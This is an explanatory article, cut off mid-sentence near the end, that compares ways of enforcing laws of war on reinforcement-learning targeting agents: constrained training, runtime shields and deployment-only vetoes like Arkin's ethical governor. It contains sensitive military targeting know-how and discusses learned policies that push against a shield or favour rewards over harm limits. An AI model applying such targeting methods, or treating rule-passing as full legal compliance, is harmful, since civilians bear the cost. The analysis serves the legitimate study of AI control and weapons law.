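# Runtime shields versus training-time constraints for reinforcement-learning targeting agents

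## Targeting agents, their legal rules and three places to enforce them

A targeting agent is a computer program that selects or proposes military targets, or chooses when to release a weapon. Engineers can build one with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, usually in simulation, receives a numerical reward for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. The laws of war restrict what anyone may attack, however high the reward, so the program's builders need a way to enforce those restrictions. They can include them in the training objective, so that the program learns to stay within them. They can add a separate component, called a shield, that blocks forbidden actions during both training and use. Or they can train the program without restrictions and switch on a veto only once they field it.

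These choices differ in what they guarantee about violations and in how they shape the learned behaviour. An agent that has always run with a shield may behave badly without one, or may learn to stop just short of what the shield blocks. Limiting the permitted actions also doesn't correct a reward that favours the wrong things, because the reward still determines which permitted actions the agent learns to choose. Most of the relevant measurements come from robots, spacecraft and simulated vehicles, so conclusions about weapons rest partly on analogy.

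### How a targeting agent learns

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Weapons to Targets Assignment in a Hypersonic strike* (Gaudet, Drozd and Furfaro, 2023) describes a simulation in which a group of up to 20 manoeuvring missiles arrives over an area with up to 12 moving targets. The targets have moved one to three kilometres since the last reconnaissance, so a plan drawn up before launch may no longer fit. The missiles' sensors reach about 30 km, which leaves 8 to 16 seconds between a usable image and impact. An onboard system has to assign missiles to targets within that time.

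A conventional optimisation solver can find a very good assignment, but it took about two seconds on average and more than a minute in the worst case. The learned program took about 1.5 milliseconds on average and never more than 28 milliseconds. Across 30,000 simulated engagements, its median score was 92% of the solver's, compared with 62% for a simple hand-written rule of thumb.

In reinforcement-learning terms, the *state* is the full situation at a given moment, including the position and speed of everything and the true value of each target. The agent receives only an *observation* of it, here a grid with three entries for each missile-target pair: whether the missile can reach the target, how long it would take, and the sensor's reading of the target's value. An *action* assigns one target to each missile. An *episode* is one complete run of the task, and the *reward* is the number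 the agent receives, here the total value of the targets destroyed. The *policy*, here a neural network, is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it proposes.

The agent trains over many rounds of trial and adjustment. For each missile, the network gives every possible target a probability, then draws an assignment at random according to those probabilities. A simulator runs the engagement. Each update then makes assignments slightly more probable if they scored better than expected and less probable if they scored worse. Gaudet and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes per round and capped how far the probabilities could move at each update. Because the draw is random, the agent also tries poor options while it learns. In use, the network outputs the most probable assignment instead of drawing one at random.

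Many tasks involve a long string of actions, with rewards arriving along the way. Designers then usually apply *discounting*: they multiply a reward by a factor slightly below one for every step of delay, so that with a factor of 0.9 a reward of 10 two steps ahead counts as 8.1. The quantity that training tries to make as large as possible is the expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

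where π is the policy, s and a are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and T is the last step. The symbol E means an average over everything that chance can vary, including the agent's own random choices. Because it is an average, a policy can have a high expected return and still produce a terrible outcome now and then.

In the missile case the sum has only one term, because the agent makes a single decision at the start and receives a single reward at the end. This set-up is called a contextual bandit. The simulation contains no legal rule, and the only limit on an assignment is physical: the missile must be pointing within 15 degrees of the target.

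Military researchers also apply reinforcement learning to wargames. In the doctoral dissertation *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, Black (2024), a US Marine Corps officer, built agents for combat simulations. They included a hybrid in which a learned policy made the high-level decisions and hand-written scripts carried out the low-level tasks. Engineers commonly combine learned and hand-written parts this way, and a shield is another example.

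### Which rules of war a program can test

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts the core principles of distinction and proportionality as binding on its forces. Article 51 protects civilians from attack, and Article 57 lists the precautions an attacker must take, but few of these duties are written in a form that software can check.

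A no-strike list is easy to check. Planners record the coordinates of hospitals, places of worship, dams and other protected sites, and a program rejects any proposed aim point within a set distance of an entry. The test is exact, but its result depends on the list's accuracy, and a field hospital that opened yesterday may be missing. A fixed cap on estimated civilian harm is equally easy to check once an estimate exists, because the program only has to compare two numbers.

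Distinction, the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, is harder. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian. A program can do this only through a classifier, a component that assigns labels such as "military truck" or "bus" to sensor data, so the program tests only the label. Suppose that one in every hundred vehicles labelled military is civilian. Even if a veto correctly blocks every strike on a vehicle labelled civilian, about one in every hundred strikes it allows will be on a civilian vehicle.

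Gaudet and colleagues modelled a milder sensor error in their simulation, a 10% chance that the sensor reads a target's value one class too high or too low. When they doubled that rate, the policy's median score fell by less than 2%. Misjudging whether a target is lawful is a far more serious error in law, but it would not necessarily lower a mission score any more than misjudging the target's value does.

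Article 51 prohibits an attack whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Applying this rule takes judgement, because harm and advantage both vary from strike to strike and the treaty sets no formula for weighing them. A cap of five units of harm does not account for military advantage. It would permit a strike with an estimated harm of four against a lorry of almost no military value, which a court might well call excessive, and forbid a strike with an estimated harm of seven against a launcher about to fire on a city, which a court might accept. A program can use a cap as a proxy for proportionality, but staying under the cap does not guarantee that a policy complies with Article 51.

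A single yes-or-no test at launch cannot cover two further duties in Article 57. Where an attacker can choose between several objectives that offer a similar military advantage, it must choose the one expected to endanger civilians least, so the lawfulness of a strike can depend on the alternatives. An attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. In a missile's last ten seconds, any such reconsideration has to happen in software.

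### What policy requires as of late 2026

US policy on these weapons rests on Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action from an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* places the dividing line at who makes the judgement about the target. By that test, the missile agent described above would be part of an autonomous weapon, while a program that suggests targets for an officer to approve would be part of a semi-autonomous one. A system's technical capability does not determine its category. Anduril, a US defence company, markets its Altius drones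 as able to carry out a whole mission, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each engagement.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a Washington think tank's analysis of the version then in force, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the directive and that anyone proposing such a weapon must pass a demanding senior review or qualify for an exemption. The policy requires that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard with no agreed definition. US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the situation. Commanders and operators must also follow the law of war, applicable treaties, weapon safety rules and the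 rules of engagement. The 2023 revision kept this duty, according to the US Department of Defense's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The department does not appear to have published a new version by late November, so the 2023 requirements are the best guide to what applies.

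The memorandum also calls for military AI to be both "steerable" and "controllable", without ranking the two. Its definitions match training-time constraints and runtime shields fairly well. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, which a training-time constraint attempts to do. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which a shield does.

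Military AI projects vary in how closely they follow the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of the US Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the tenets are guidance rather than binding instructions. Still, uncertainty about monitoring is a concern for any approach that relies on catching bad actions at run time.

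International law has no specific rules for targeting agents yet, so they fall under the same general law as any other means of attack. A week of United Nations talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a treaty.

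### Three places to enforce a rule

**Constrained training.** The designers define a cost alongside the reward, for example 1 for every strike that breaks the rule and 0 for every other action. Training then searches for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost per episode stays below a fixed *cost budget*. After training, nothing checks the policy's actions against the rule, so compliance depends on the network's weights, where what the policy learned about the rule is mixed in with everything else it learned. This makes the fielded system simple and lets the policy account for the rule in its plans from the start, for instance by preferring an approach that leads to permitted targets. However, a new rule requires new training.

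**A shield in the loop.** A shield, also called a safety filter or run-time assurance, is a component outside the policy that blocks or replaces actions that would break a stated rule. The policy outputs a *proposed action*. The shield tests it, typically against a model of what could happen next, and either passes it or substitutes a *fallback action* such as holding fire. The action carried out is the *executed action*, and each intervention by the shield is an *override*. A shield in the loop also operates during training, so the policy learns from rewards that follow from executed actions. An aircraft can hold fire, but a missile seconds from impact will come down somewhere, so its fallback would have to be a safe place that it can still reach. The shield has to intervene while such a place is within reach, which may be well before the forbidden strike.

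A **deployment-only veto** uses the same component but adds it only after the policy has been trained. A government can put a veto around a policy it bought from a contractor, and when the rules of engagement change, it can edit the veto without changing the policy. But because the policy never trained with the veto, it may keep proposing the same forbidden strike, and an override may put it in situations that it seldom or never encountered in training.

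### What a guarantee can mean

Advocates of each approach speak of guarantees, and they do not mean the same thing by the word.

In the strictest sense, enforcing a rule means that the agent never violates it at any step of any run, whatever the policy proposes and whatever random events occur. A shield can aim for this because it checks each action before the agent takes it.

A weaker meaning is a bounded probability, where the chance of any violation in an episode stays below some figure, say 1%. How close this comes to never depends on how often the agent acts. Over 1,000 independent engagements with a 1% chance each, about ten would contain a violation, and the chance of no violations is roughly 1 in 23,000. Directive 3000.09 uses language of this kind, since its purpose includes minimising "the probability and consequences" of failures but it does not promise that failures will never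 happen.

Constrained training requires the expected number of violations per episode to stay below a budget. A budget of 0.01 allows one violation in every hundredth episode, or a hundred violations in a single episode out of ten thousand. The budget also limits the probability of a violation, since each episode that goes wrong adds at least one to the count. With an average of 0.01, at most 1% of episodes can contain a violation. Limiting only the probability would not limit the average, because a bad episode could contain any number of violations. When the constraint applies to the average amount of harm instead of the number of violations, it gives less protection. An average harm of 5 is compatible with no harm in nine episodes and a harm of 50 in the tenth.

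All of these are statements about quantities the system can compute. If the harm estimate is too low, or the classifier has labelled a bus as a troop carrier, civilians can die even though a guarantee of no violation on any run holds as proved.

### A strike decision with four options

A small example is enough to compare the mechanisms. An agent makes one decision per episode, as with the missiles, and the decision is the same every time. It can launch strike A, B or C, or hold fire. Each option has a fixed reward, representing its value to the mission, and a fixed estimate of civilian harm. The rule forbids any action with an estimated harm above 5.

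| Option | Reward | Estimated harm | Permitted by the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike A | 10 | 6 | No |
| Strike B | 8 | 4.9 | Yes |
| Strike C | 7 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Hold fire | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Suppose first that nobody enforces the rule anywhere. The untrained policy chooses each option with probability one quarter, so its expected return is (10 + 8 + 7 + 0) / 4 = 6.25. All three strikes return more than this, so training at first makes them more probable and holding fire less probable. Strike A gains probability fastest because its return exceeds the expected return by 3.75, compared with 1.75 for B and 0.75 for C. As A becomes more probable, the expected return rises. Strike C starts to become less probable once the expected return passes 7, and strike B once it passes 8. Discounting makes no difference because there is only one step.

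Training does not use the harm column, so the agent learns to launch strike A essentially every time, for an expected return of 10. The strike's estimated harm is 6, so each launch breaks the rule.

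## The ethical governor of 2009: a veto added at deployment

The simplest way to stop the agent from launching strike A is to leave its policy unchanged and put a check between the policy and the weapon. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues built an early check like this with US Army funding and published the design in 2009. They called it the ethical governor, after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines running within set bounds. It is a deployment-only veto because it depends little on the rest of the robot's software, so engineers can add it to someone else's controller.

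### How the governor tests a strike

Write ρ for the response that the controller proposes, and P for the set of lethal responses that the rules permit in the current situation. For a lethal response, the governor's basic function is

$$G(\rho) = \begin{cases} \rho & \text{if } \rho \in P \\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where ∅ is the null response, meaning that the robot does not use lethal force. Nobody can list every permitted response in advance, so the governor works out whether ρ belongs to P by testing it against written constraints.

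Each constraint is a database record that marks it as a prohibition or an obligation, gives its legal origin and a description for human readers, and shows whether it is active on the current mission. The software itself uses only a logical formula. The prohibition on attacking cultural property, for example, applies when the robot has identified the target with enough certainty and the target is close to a cultural landmark. Constraints from the laws of war sit in a long-term store, which nobody can change without two-key permission. A short-term store holds constraints from the rules of engagement, the orders that set when forces may fire on a particular mission.

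A separate process gives the governor statements based on sensor readings, maps and mission data, for instance that the target is inside a permitted zone or near a hospital. The design assumes that the robot's perception attaches a degree of certainty to each label, such as "combatant", and compares it with a minimum fixed before the mission. The governor rebuilds the whole set of statements every time the controller proposes an action.

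The governor tests the prohibitions first and suppresses the attack if the formula of any active prohibition is true. If none is, it looks for an obligation, such as an order to engage enemy convoys, and suppresses the attack unless it finds one that applies. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) explain in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that requiring an obligation makes it clearer who is responsible for any force the robot uses, because an operator has to read and accept each obligation before the mission.

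An attack that gets this far goes to a harm estimator. The estimator starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and searches the positions from which the aircraft could release it. It discards positions that would break a prohibition, estimates the casualties and structural damage for the rest, and keeps the position with the lowest estimate. Each target has a military necessity rating from 1 to 5, and a table sets the collateral damage permitted at each level. It permits none at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. If the lowest estimate exceeds the limit, the estimator moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. If it runs out of weapons, the governor suppresses the attack. The numbers in the prototype were all hypothetical.

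After suppressing an attack, the governor warns the operator and sends the planning software a list of the constraints the attack did not meet, so that the software can look for another plan.

### Two demonstrations in a simulator

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. The drone flew along a set path through two zones where its orders allowed attacks. The targets had a military necessity of 2.

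In the first scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. It re-enacts a 2006 event in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The controller proposed an attack, but the governor suppressed it because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, and reported which constraint had blocked it.

In the second scenario, the drone found a convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition ruled out attacking the convoy, and an obligation to engage convoys applied. The most effective weapon was the GBU-12, which had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and could injure or kill non-combatants within 2,000 feet. The estimator rejected release positions that would damage the hospital or the apartment building and found one that spared both. The bomb could still kill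 the people in the taxi, but the table allowed those deaths.

The order of the search affected this outcome, because the estimator stops at the first weapon whose harm is within the limit and so never evaluated the Hellfire. In the same weapons data, a Hellfire endangered non-combatants only within 20 feet, though it had a 20% chance of destroying the convoy. Four Hellfires with independent 20% chances would have had a 59% chance of destroying it. Article 57 also requires feasible precautions in the choice of weapon, so a military lawyer would probably want firing several Hellfires to be considered.

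Neither scenario involved a learned policy. The team set the controller to propose an attack on every enemy target it identified, which gave the governor attacks to block. Two scripted cases are enough to show that the software applies its rules as written, but they don't provide an error rate.

### What the governor guarantees

If perception is correct and every lethal action passes through the check, no lethal action breaks a listed constraint on any run. This guarantee is of the strictest kind, so engineers could replace the scripted controller with a learned policy without weakening it. However, it ensures that the robot keeps to the law only if the list is also complete, and any of these three conditions can fail.

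The governor blocks an attack if the robot can't identify the target, but it errs towards firing when it lacks information about a protected site nearby, such as a hospital or cemetery. If its map leaves out the cemetery, for example, the statement about a cultural landmark never appears, so the formula does not come out true and the prohibition does not apply.

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, doubted that perception could meet the condition. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he wrote that sensors might establish that something is a human being but little more. The 1977 protocol defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer little to encode. He also pointed to the Harpy, an Israeli munition that dives on radars its database does not list as friendly. It cannot tell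 whether a radar is on an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, accepted that telling combatants from non-combatants was one of the "daunting problems remaining". Image recognition has improved greatly since then, which weakens Sharkey's point about sensors more than his point about definitions. Recognising a rifle doesn't establish whether the man carrying it is a fighter or a farmer guarding his sheep.

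A constraint list can be incomplete or contain conflicting rules. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that the prototype's constraints might not capture everything a battlefield requires. In *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, an interview by Reisener and Lehr (2012), the philosopher Andreas Matthias gave an example of conflict from the rules of engagement for Kosovo, which Arkin quotes in his book. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects from attack, while another makes an enemy aircraft a legitimate target when it flies over enemy territory, which on Matthias's reading includes airliners. The governor partly addresses this conflict by testing prohibitions first. If programmers had encoded the protection of civilians as a prohibition, and the sensors had labelled the aircraft as civilian, the governor would block the attack. However, the software would settle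 the contradiction by the order of its tests, whereas a human officer who noticed it could ask a superior what the rules meant.

The last condition, that every lethal action passes through the check, fails if an operator can bypass the governor, and Arkin and colleagues designed such a bypass. The governor's verdict is a true-or-false variable called permission to fire, which the operator can reverse with a signal. Two people should have to give coded authorisation to allow a forbidden attack, after the operator has read an explanation of each violation, and the system notifies higher authorities. A single operator can stop a permitted attack at once. The designers added that it might be wise to leave out the option to allow forbidden attacks, so that the system could err only towards not firing.

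Taken literally, the rule can also permit an attack that the operator tried to stop. Suppose the operator sends the signal to stop a permitted attack, and a moment later the governor detects a hospital and withdraws its permission. The rule would then permit the attack, because the signal reverses the new verdict as well. Separate signals for stopping and allowing an attack would avoid this.

The governor is also hard to apply to a program that only recommends targets to an officer, because a recommendation is not a lethal action and the officer may pass it to an aircraft that has no governor.

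### Matthias, Sharkey and Arkin's replies

Sharkey called the governor a "back-end system" because it relied on information from other systems that nobody had yet built. He went too far in adding that it had no inference engine, since the prototype included a simple logic interpreter.

His objection about proportionality is stronger. He distinguished the easy problem of choosing a weapon and aim point that reduce collateral damage from the hard problem of deciding whether the military advantage justifies an attack at all. If 200 children are in a school near the target, software that solves the easy problem might reduce the deaths to 50, but somebody still has to decide whether to strike. Arkin's harm estimator addresses the easy problem. Its table also covers the hard one, but only by applying decisions people made in advance about the target's necessity level and how much harm each level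 would excuse. At level 5 the table permits high collateral damage and sets no upper limit.

Sharkey also objected to the vocabulary. Another part of Arkin's architecture has a variable named "guilt" that rises with each perceived violation and disables the weapons once it passes a threshold. Sharkey compared it to a thermostat and suggested the more neutral name "weapons disabler". Words like "guilt" and "ethical" could mislead the officials who decide whether to buy the software, even though they don't affect which strikes it blocks. In 2012, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, gave a related warning that treating unmanned systems as if they could reason about morality distracts from writing suitable rules of engagement.

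Matthias's main objection, in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), concerns incentives. The owner of a steam engine wants its governor to work, but the people who design and operate an armed robot also want it to win, and a working governor will sometimes block attacks that would help them. Matthias concluded that this conflict of interest makes effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposed. In the interview with Reisener and Lehr, he added that the military writes the rules of engagement in secret and keeps the program code secret, and he called for independent third parties to build such modules. "Impossible" seems too strong, since armies do restrain themselves even when it puts them at a disadvantage, as the US military did at the funeral in 2006. But someone inside the military could loosen a constraint without outsiders finding out, and nothing in the governor's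 logic prevents that.

Arkin's replies to his critics mostly concern the standard of comparison. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he described his work as "baby-steps", tested only in simulation and not ready for the field, and argued that the benchmark should be how human soldiers behave. In a 2006 US Army survey that he cites, about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating non-combatants, for example by hitting them or damaging their property without need. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure. His comparison also requires an error rate for the robot, which the two scenarios do not provide. Arkin supported a moratorium until the technology meets international standards, but considered calls for an outright ban premature. In a chapter for the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), he judged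 that battlefield use was probably still "a decade or two away".

Arkin and colleagues also answered Matthias's earlier argument that nobody can fairly hold an operator responsible for a machine whose learning makes its behaviour unpredictable. They replied that people can read the governor's constraints and that any changes to them happen between missions, with the operator's knowledge. They did not advocate neural-network learning for the ethical components. Their answer covers the veto but not a learned policy whose proposals the governor checks. The operator could find out why the governor blocked a strike, but not why the policy proposed that strike or what it would propose next.

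### Constraints inside the mission plan

A group from the US Naval Postgraduate School and the defence company Raytheon builds the ethical constraints into the mission plan. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) represents a mission as a graph of goals, such as searching an area or taking a sample. Each goal has three kinds of exit: one for success, one for failure beyond recovery, and a constraint exit, which the vehicle takes when it recognises that continuing would break an ethical constraint. The constraint exit often leads to a different goal that the planners have chosen for that case. For instance, planners can require the vehicle to consult a human commander before it uses lethal force.

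Before the mission, software translates the plan into formal logic and checks it. It can prove that the vehicles are capable of the tasks and that no possible run of the plan ignores a constraint. The designers at first restricted loops in the plan to make the proofs workable, and later allowed them with time limits. The proofs also assume, much as Arkin does, that the model correctly lists which violations each vehicle can recognise in advance. Arkin's chapter for UNODA reports tests in which an undersea vehicle had to complete a search while staying out of forbidden regions.

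The governor can be added to a controller whose workings nobody understands, but the Naval Postgraduate School's method needs a plan that people can read and software can check, and a neural network contains no such plan. Brutzman and colleagues are also wary of learned policies because one that learns from rewards may put the mission goal ahead of ethical behaviour, and it is difficult to prove that it won't. Engineers could use a learned policy for a single goal, such as the search, and keep the graph around it. The proof would then cover the moves between goals but not the actions within the learned one.

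The constraint exit also requires planners to decide beforehand what the vehicle will do instead of a forbidden action. In Arkin's basic function, the substitute is always the null response.

### The same veto over a learned policy

With the governor's veto added, the trained agent from the four-option example proposes strike A essentially every time. The veto blocks it, the agent holds fire and the return is 0. Training has ended, so the policy proposes A again in the next episode. Over 100 episodes, the veto overrides the policy about 100 times and the agent launches almost no strikes, even though two permitted strikes were available each time.

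An untrained policy that chose among the four options at random would do better, with an expected return of (0 + 8 + 7 + 0) / 4 = 3.75 under the same veto. The trained agent does worse than chance because it was trained on a task in which strike A was available.

Suppose instead that when the veto blocks a proposal, the system goes down the policy's ranking until it reaches a permitted option. Strike B ranks second because training left it more probable than C, so the agent executes B every time, for a return of 8. If the system instead fell back to the permitted strike with the lowest estimated harm, similar to how Arkin's estimator chooses among release positions, the agent would execute strike C, for a return of 7.

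| Fallback after the veto blocks A | Executed action | Return | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null response | Hold fire | 0 | 0 |
| Policy's next permitted choice | Strike B | 8 | 4.9 |
| Permitted strike with the least harm | Strike C | 7 | 0.5 |

The policy and the rule are the same in every row. The veto rejects the policy's first choice every time, so the fallback determines what the agent does. More generally, when each episode is a single decision and the veto blocks a fraction *q* of proposals, the expected return is

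$$J = (1-q)\,J_{\text{passed}} + q\,J_{\text{fallback}}$$

where the two terms on the right use the average return from proposals that pass and from fallback actions. In the example *q* is essentially 1, so only the fallback term matters. If the veto blocked one proposal in ten, the fallback would decide a tenth of the actions, and those would be the cases in which the rule made a difference.

Using the policy's next choice works well here partly because the example is small. Once training strongly favours A, the agent rarely tries B or C, so their ranking depends mainly on its early experience. That is enough to rank four fixed options, but with hundreds of options and constantly changing situations, the second choice may be little better than a guess. The ranking also reflects only the reward, so it puts B ahead of C for one extra point, even though B's estimated harm is almost ten times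 as high.

The null response is a good fallback only where doing nothing is safe. Arkin's drone could fly on, but if a drone defending a convoy holds fire, the people in the convoy may be killed. Over a longer mission, holding fire can also leave the agent facing the same target with the same observation, so that it proposes the same strike again. Experiments with trained agents have measured both this kind of oscillation and the loss of performance. In Arkin's first scenario, the drone resumed its flight path after the veto, which took it away from the cemetery, and the planning software received the reason for the veto. A neural network can't use that information unless it has a suitable input and was trained with it. Engineers can still read the log, and a hundred blocked launches of strike A would be a reason to re-examine the reward.

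## The synthesised shield of 2018: ruling out violations in a model

Arkin's governor checks an attack against the situation when the controller proposes it, but some violations only occur later. For example, a bus can turn into the street after the aircraft has released the bomb. If nobody can divert the bomb by then, the last useful check was at release. A shield for such cases has to compute beforehand which actions still leave a way to keep the rule.

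Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how to compute such a shield automatically from a written rule and a rough model of the surroundings. Their method comes from reactive synthesis, a branch of computer science that generates controllers from logical specifications. They worked in Texas, Graz and Bremen, and received part of their funding from the US Air Force, the US Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The paper appeared at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2018.

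### From a written rule to a shield

The paper's main example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. A learned program opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second and, while the valve is open, flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

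The engineers first write this rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step", where a step here lasts one second. The ban on overflowing is G(level < 100). One half of the valve rule is

$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big)$$

Under this rule, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for two more steps. The method accepts only safety rules, such as "never overflow", whose violation always shows within a finite number of steps. It excludes "eventually destroy the target" because, however long the agent has waited, it might still do so.

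Software then translates the rule into an automaton, a set of states with arrows between them. The current state records just enough of the past to check whether the next step breaks the rule, in this case how recently the valve changed. An extra state, the error state, means that the rule has been broken.

The engineers also supply a second automaton, called the abstraction, which describes what the environment can do. For the tank, it tracks the water level and allows every inflow and outflow in the ranges above. It contains no probabilities and nothing about energy. It can be coarse, but it must allow everything the real tank might do.

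The software combines the two automata into a two-player game. At each step the environment picks an observation, such as the new water level, and the system then picks an action. The system wins if play never reaches the error state. Treating the water tank as an opponent means that a winning strategy works whatever the tank does. The tank game has 602 states.

Solving the game means finding the *winning region*, the set of states from which the system can avoid the error state for ever. The standard procedure starts with all states except the error state and deletes the hopeless ones round by round. If W_k is the set left after k rounds, then

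$$W_{k+1} = \{\, g \in W_k : \text{for every observation } l \text{ some action } a \text{ gives } \delta(g,l,a) \in W_k \,\}$$

where δ(g, l, a) is the state that follows g. The number of states is finite, so the deletions stop at some point, and the remaining set W is the winning region. The shield then follows directly: in state g, after observation l, it allows every action that leads to a state in W and blocks the others.

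The tank shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, which can add six litres. From 93 litres the tank reaches 99 at most, but from 94 it could reach 100. The overflow would come three seconds after the decision that caused it, and a check of the current level alone would not have prevented it.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that these shields have two properties, correctness and minimal interference. Correctness holds because every state in W has at least one action that stays in W. The shield therefore always has an action to allow, and play never reaches the error state as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, taking it leads to a violation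 with positive probability, whatever the agent does next. This makes the shield *least restrictive*, but only relative to its abstraction. A coarser abstraction rules out fewer environments, so the shield has to block more.

### Listing safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

Engineers can place the shield before or after the policy. A pre-emptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions, and the agent picks one. A corrective shield, which Alshiekh and colleagues call post-posed, lets the agent propose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

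In the four-option example, a pre-emptive shield lets the agent choose only strike B, strike C or holding fire, and training leads it to strike B, for a return of 8. With a corrective shield, the agent can propose strike A, but the shield executes a different action, and the designers must decide what reward the proposal receives. They can penalise A, which discourages the agent from proposing it but doesn't guarantee that it disappears from the final policy. Or they can credit A with the reward for the executed action. If the shield substitutes strike B, proposing A then earns 8, the same as proposing B, so training doesn't discourage the agent from proposing A. With either reward scheme, the shield has to stay on after training.

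The fallback can again follow the agent's own ranking of actions. If the shield goes through this ranking during training, the agent can learn about several actions from a single step.

A pre-emptive shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a changing list of actions. A corrective shield works with any learning algorithm, and also with a policy that has finished training, so it can serve as a veto used only in deployment. Both kinds preserve the usual convergence results, because the shield and the surroundings together form another learning environment. This generally requires the learner to observe the shield's internal state, and if a corrective shield picks replacement actions at random, their probabilities must not change over time.

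### What the experiments tested

Alshiekh and colleagues ran their shields on an ordinary desktop computer. Synthesis took seconds at most in the tasks for which they reported a time.

| Task | Rule | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | No crashes; no more than two consecutive steps on a bomb | 2 seconds |
| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid | No crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds |
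| Simulated car | No crashes into walls | 2 seconds |
| Water tank | Never dry or overflowing; each valve setting lasts | Under 1 second |
| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out; do not surface needlessly | Not given |

The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded *Seaquest* agent obeyed both of its rules and scored about the same as the unshielded agent. On the larger grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and was not penalised for corrected ones found the best route. In these tasks, the shielded agents earned at least as much reward as the unshielded ones.

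The absence of violations follows from the proof, and it adds little evidence about real surroundings, because the grid shields were built from exact models of the grids. The experiments are more informative about how much computation a shield needs, which is little for problems this small but grows quickly. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) point out that a shield computed in advance has to cover every combination of state and action, and the number of combinations rises exponentially with the number of variables. They instead compute the safety of the next few options while the agent is still carrying out its last decision, and they tested this on a two-player version of the game *Snake*.

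A policy can perform well in tests and still be unsafe. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks. On the simpler task, the five best agents had no collisions in 100 random trials. Formal verification, which searches for any input that makes a network misbehave, still found unsafe inputs for all five. With a shield, these agents' collision rates fell from between 0.21% and 0.62% to zero. The shield overrode between 5% and 11% of actions and increased the running time by a factor of 31 to 40. To reduce this overhead, Corsi and colleagues verify in advance the regions where the policy is safe and switch the shield on only outside them. For the missile agent, a fortyfold increase would mean about 60 milliseconds per decision, still a small part of the time before impact.

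### A weapon that nobody can call back

Suppose that a targeting agent may release a weapon only after two consecutive positive identifications of the target and with no protected-object warning. The weapon takes two steps to arrive, nobody can abort it in those steps, and a warning that appears during the flight also counts as a violation. With Y for "at the previous step", the rule is
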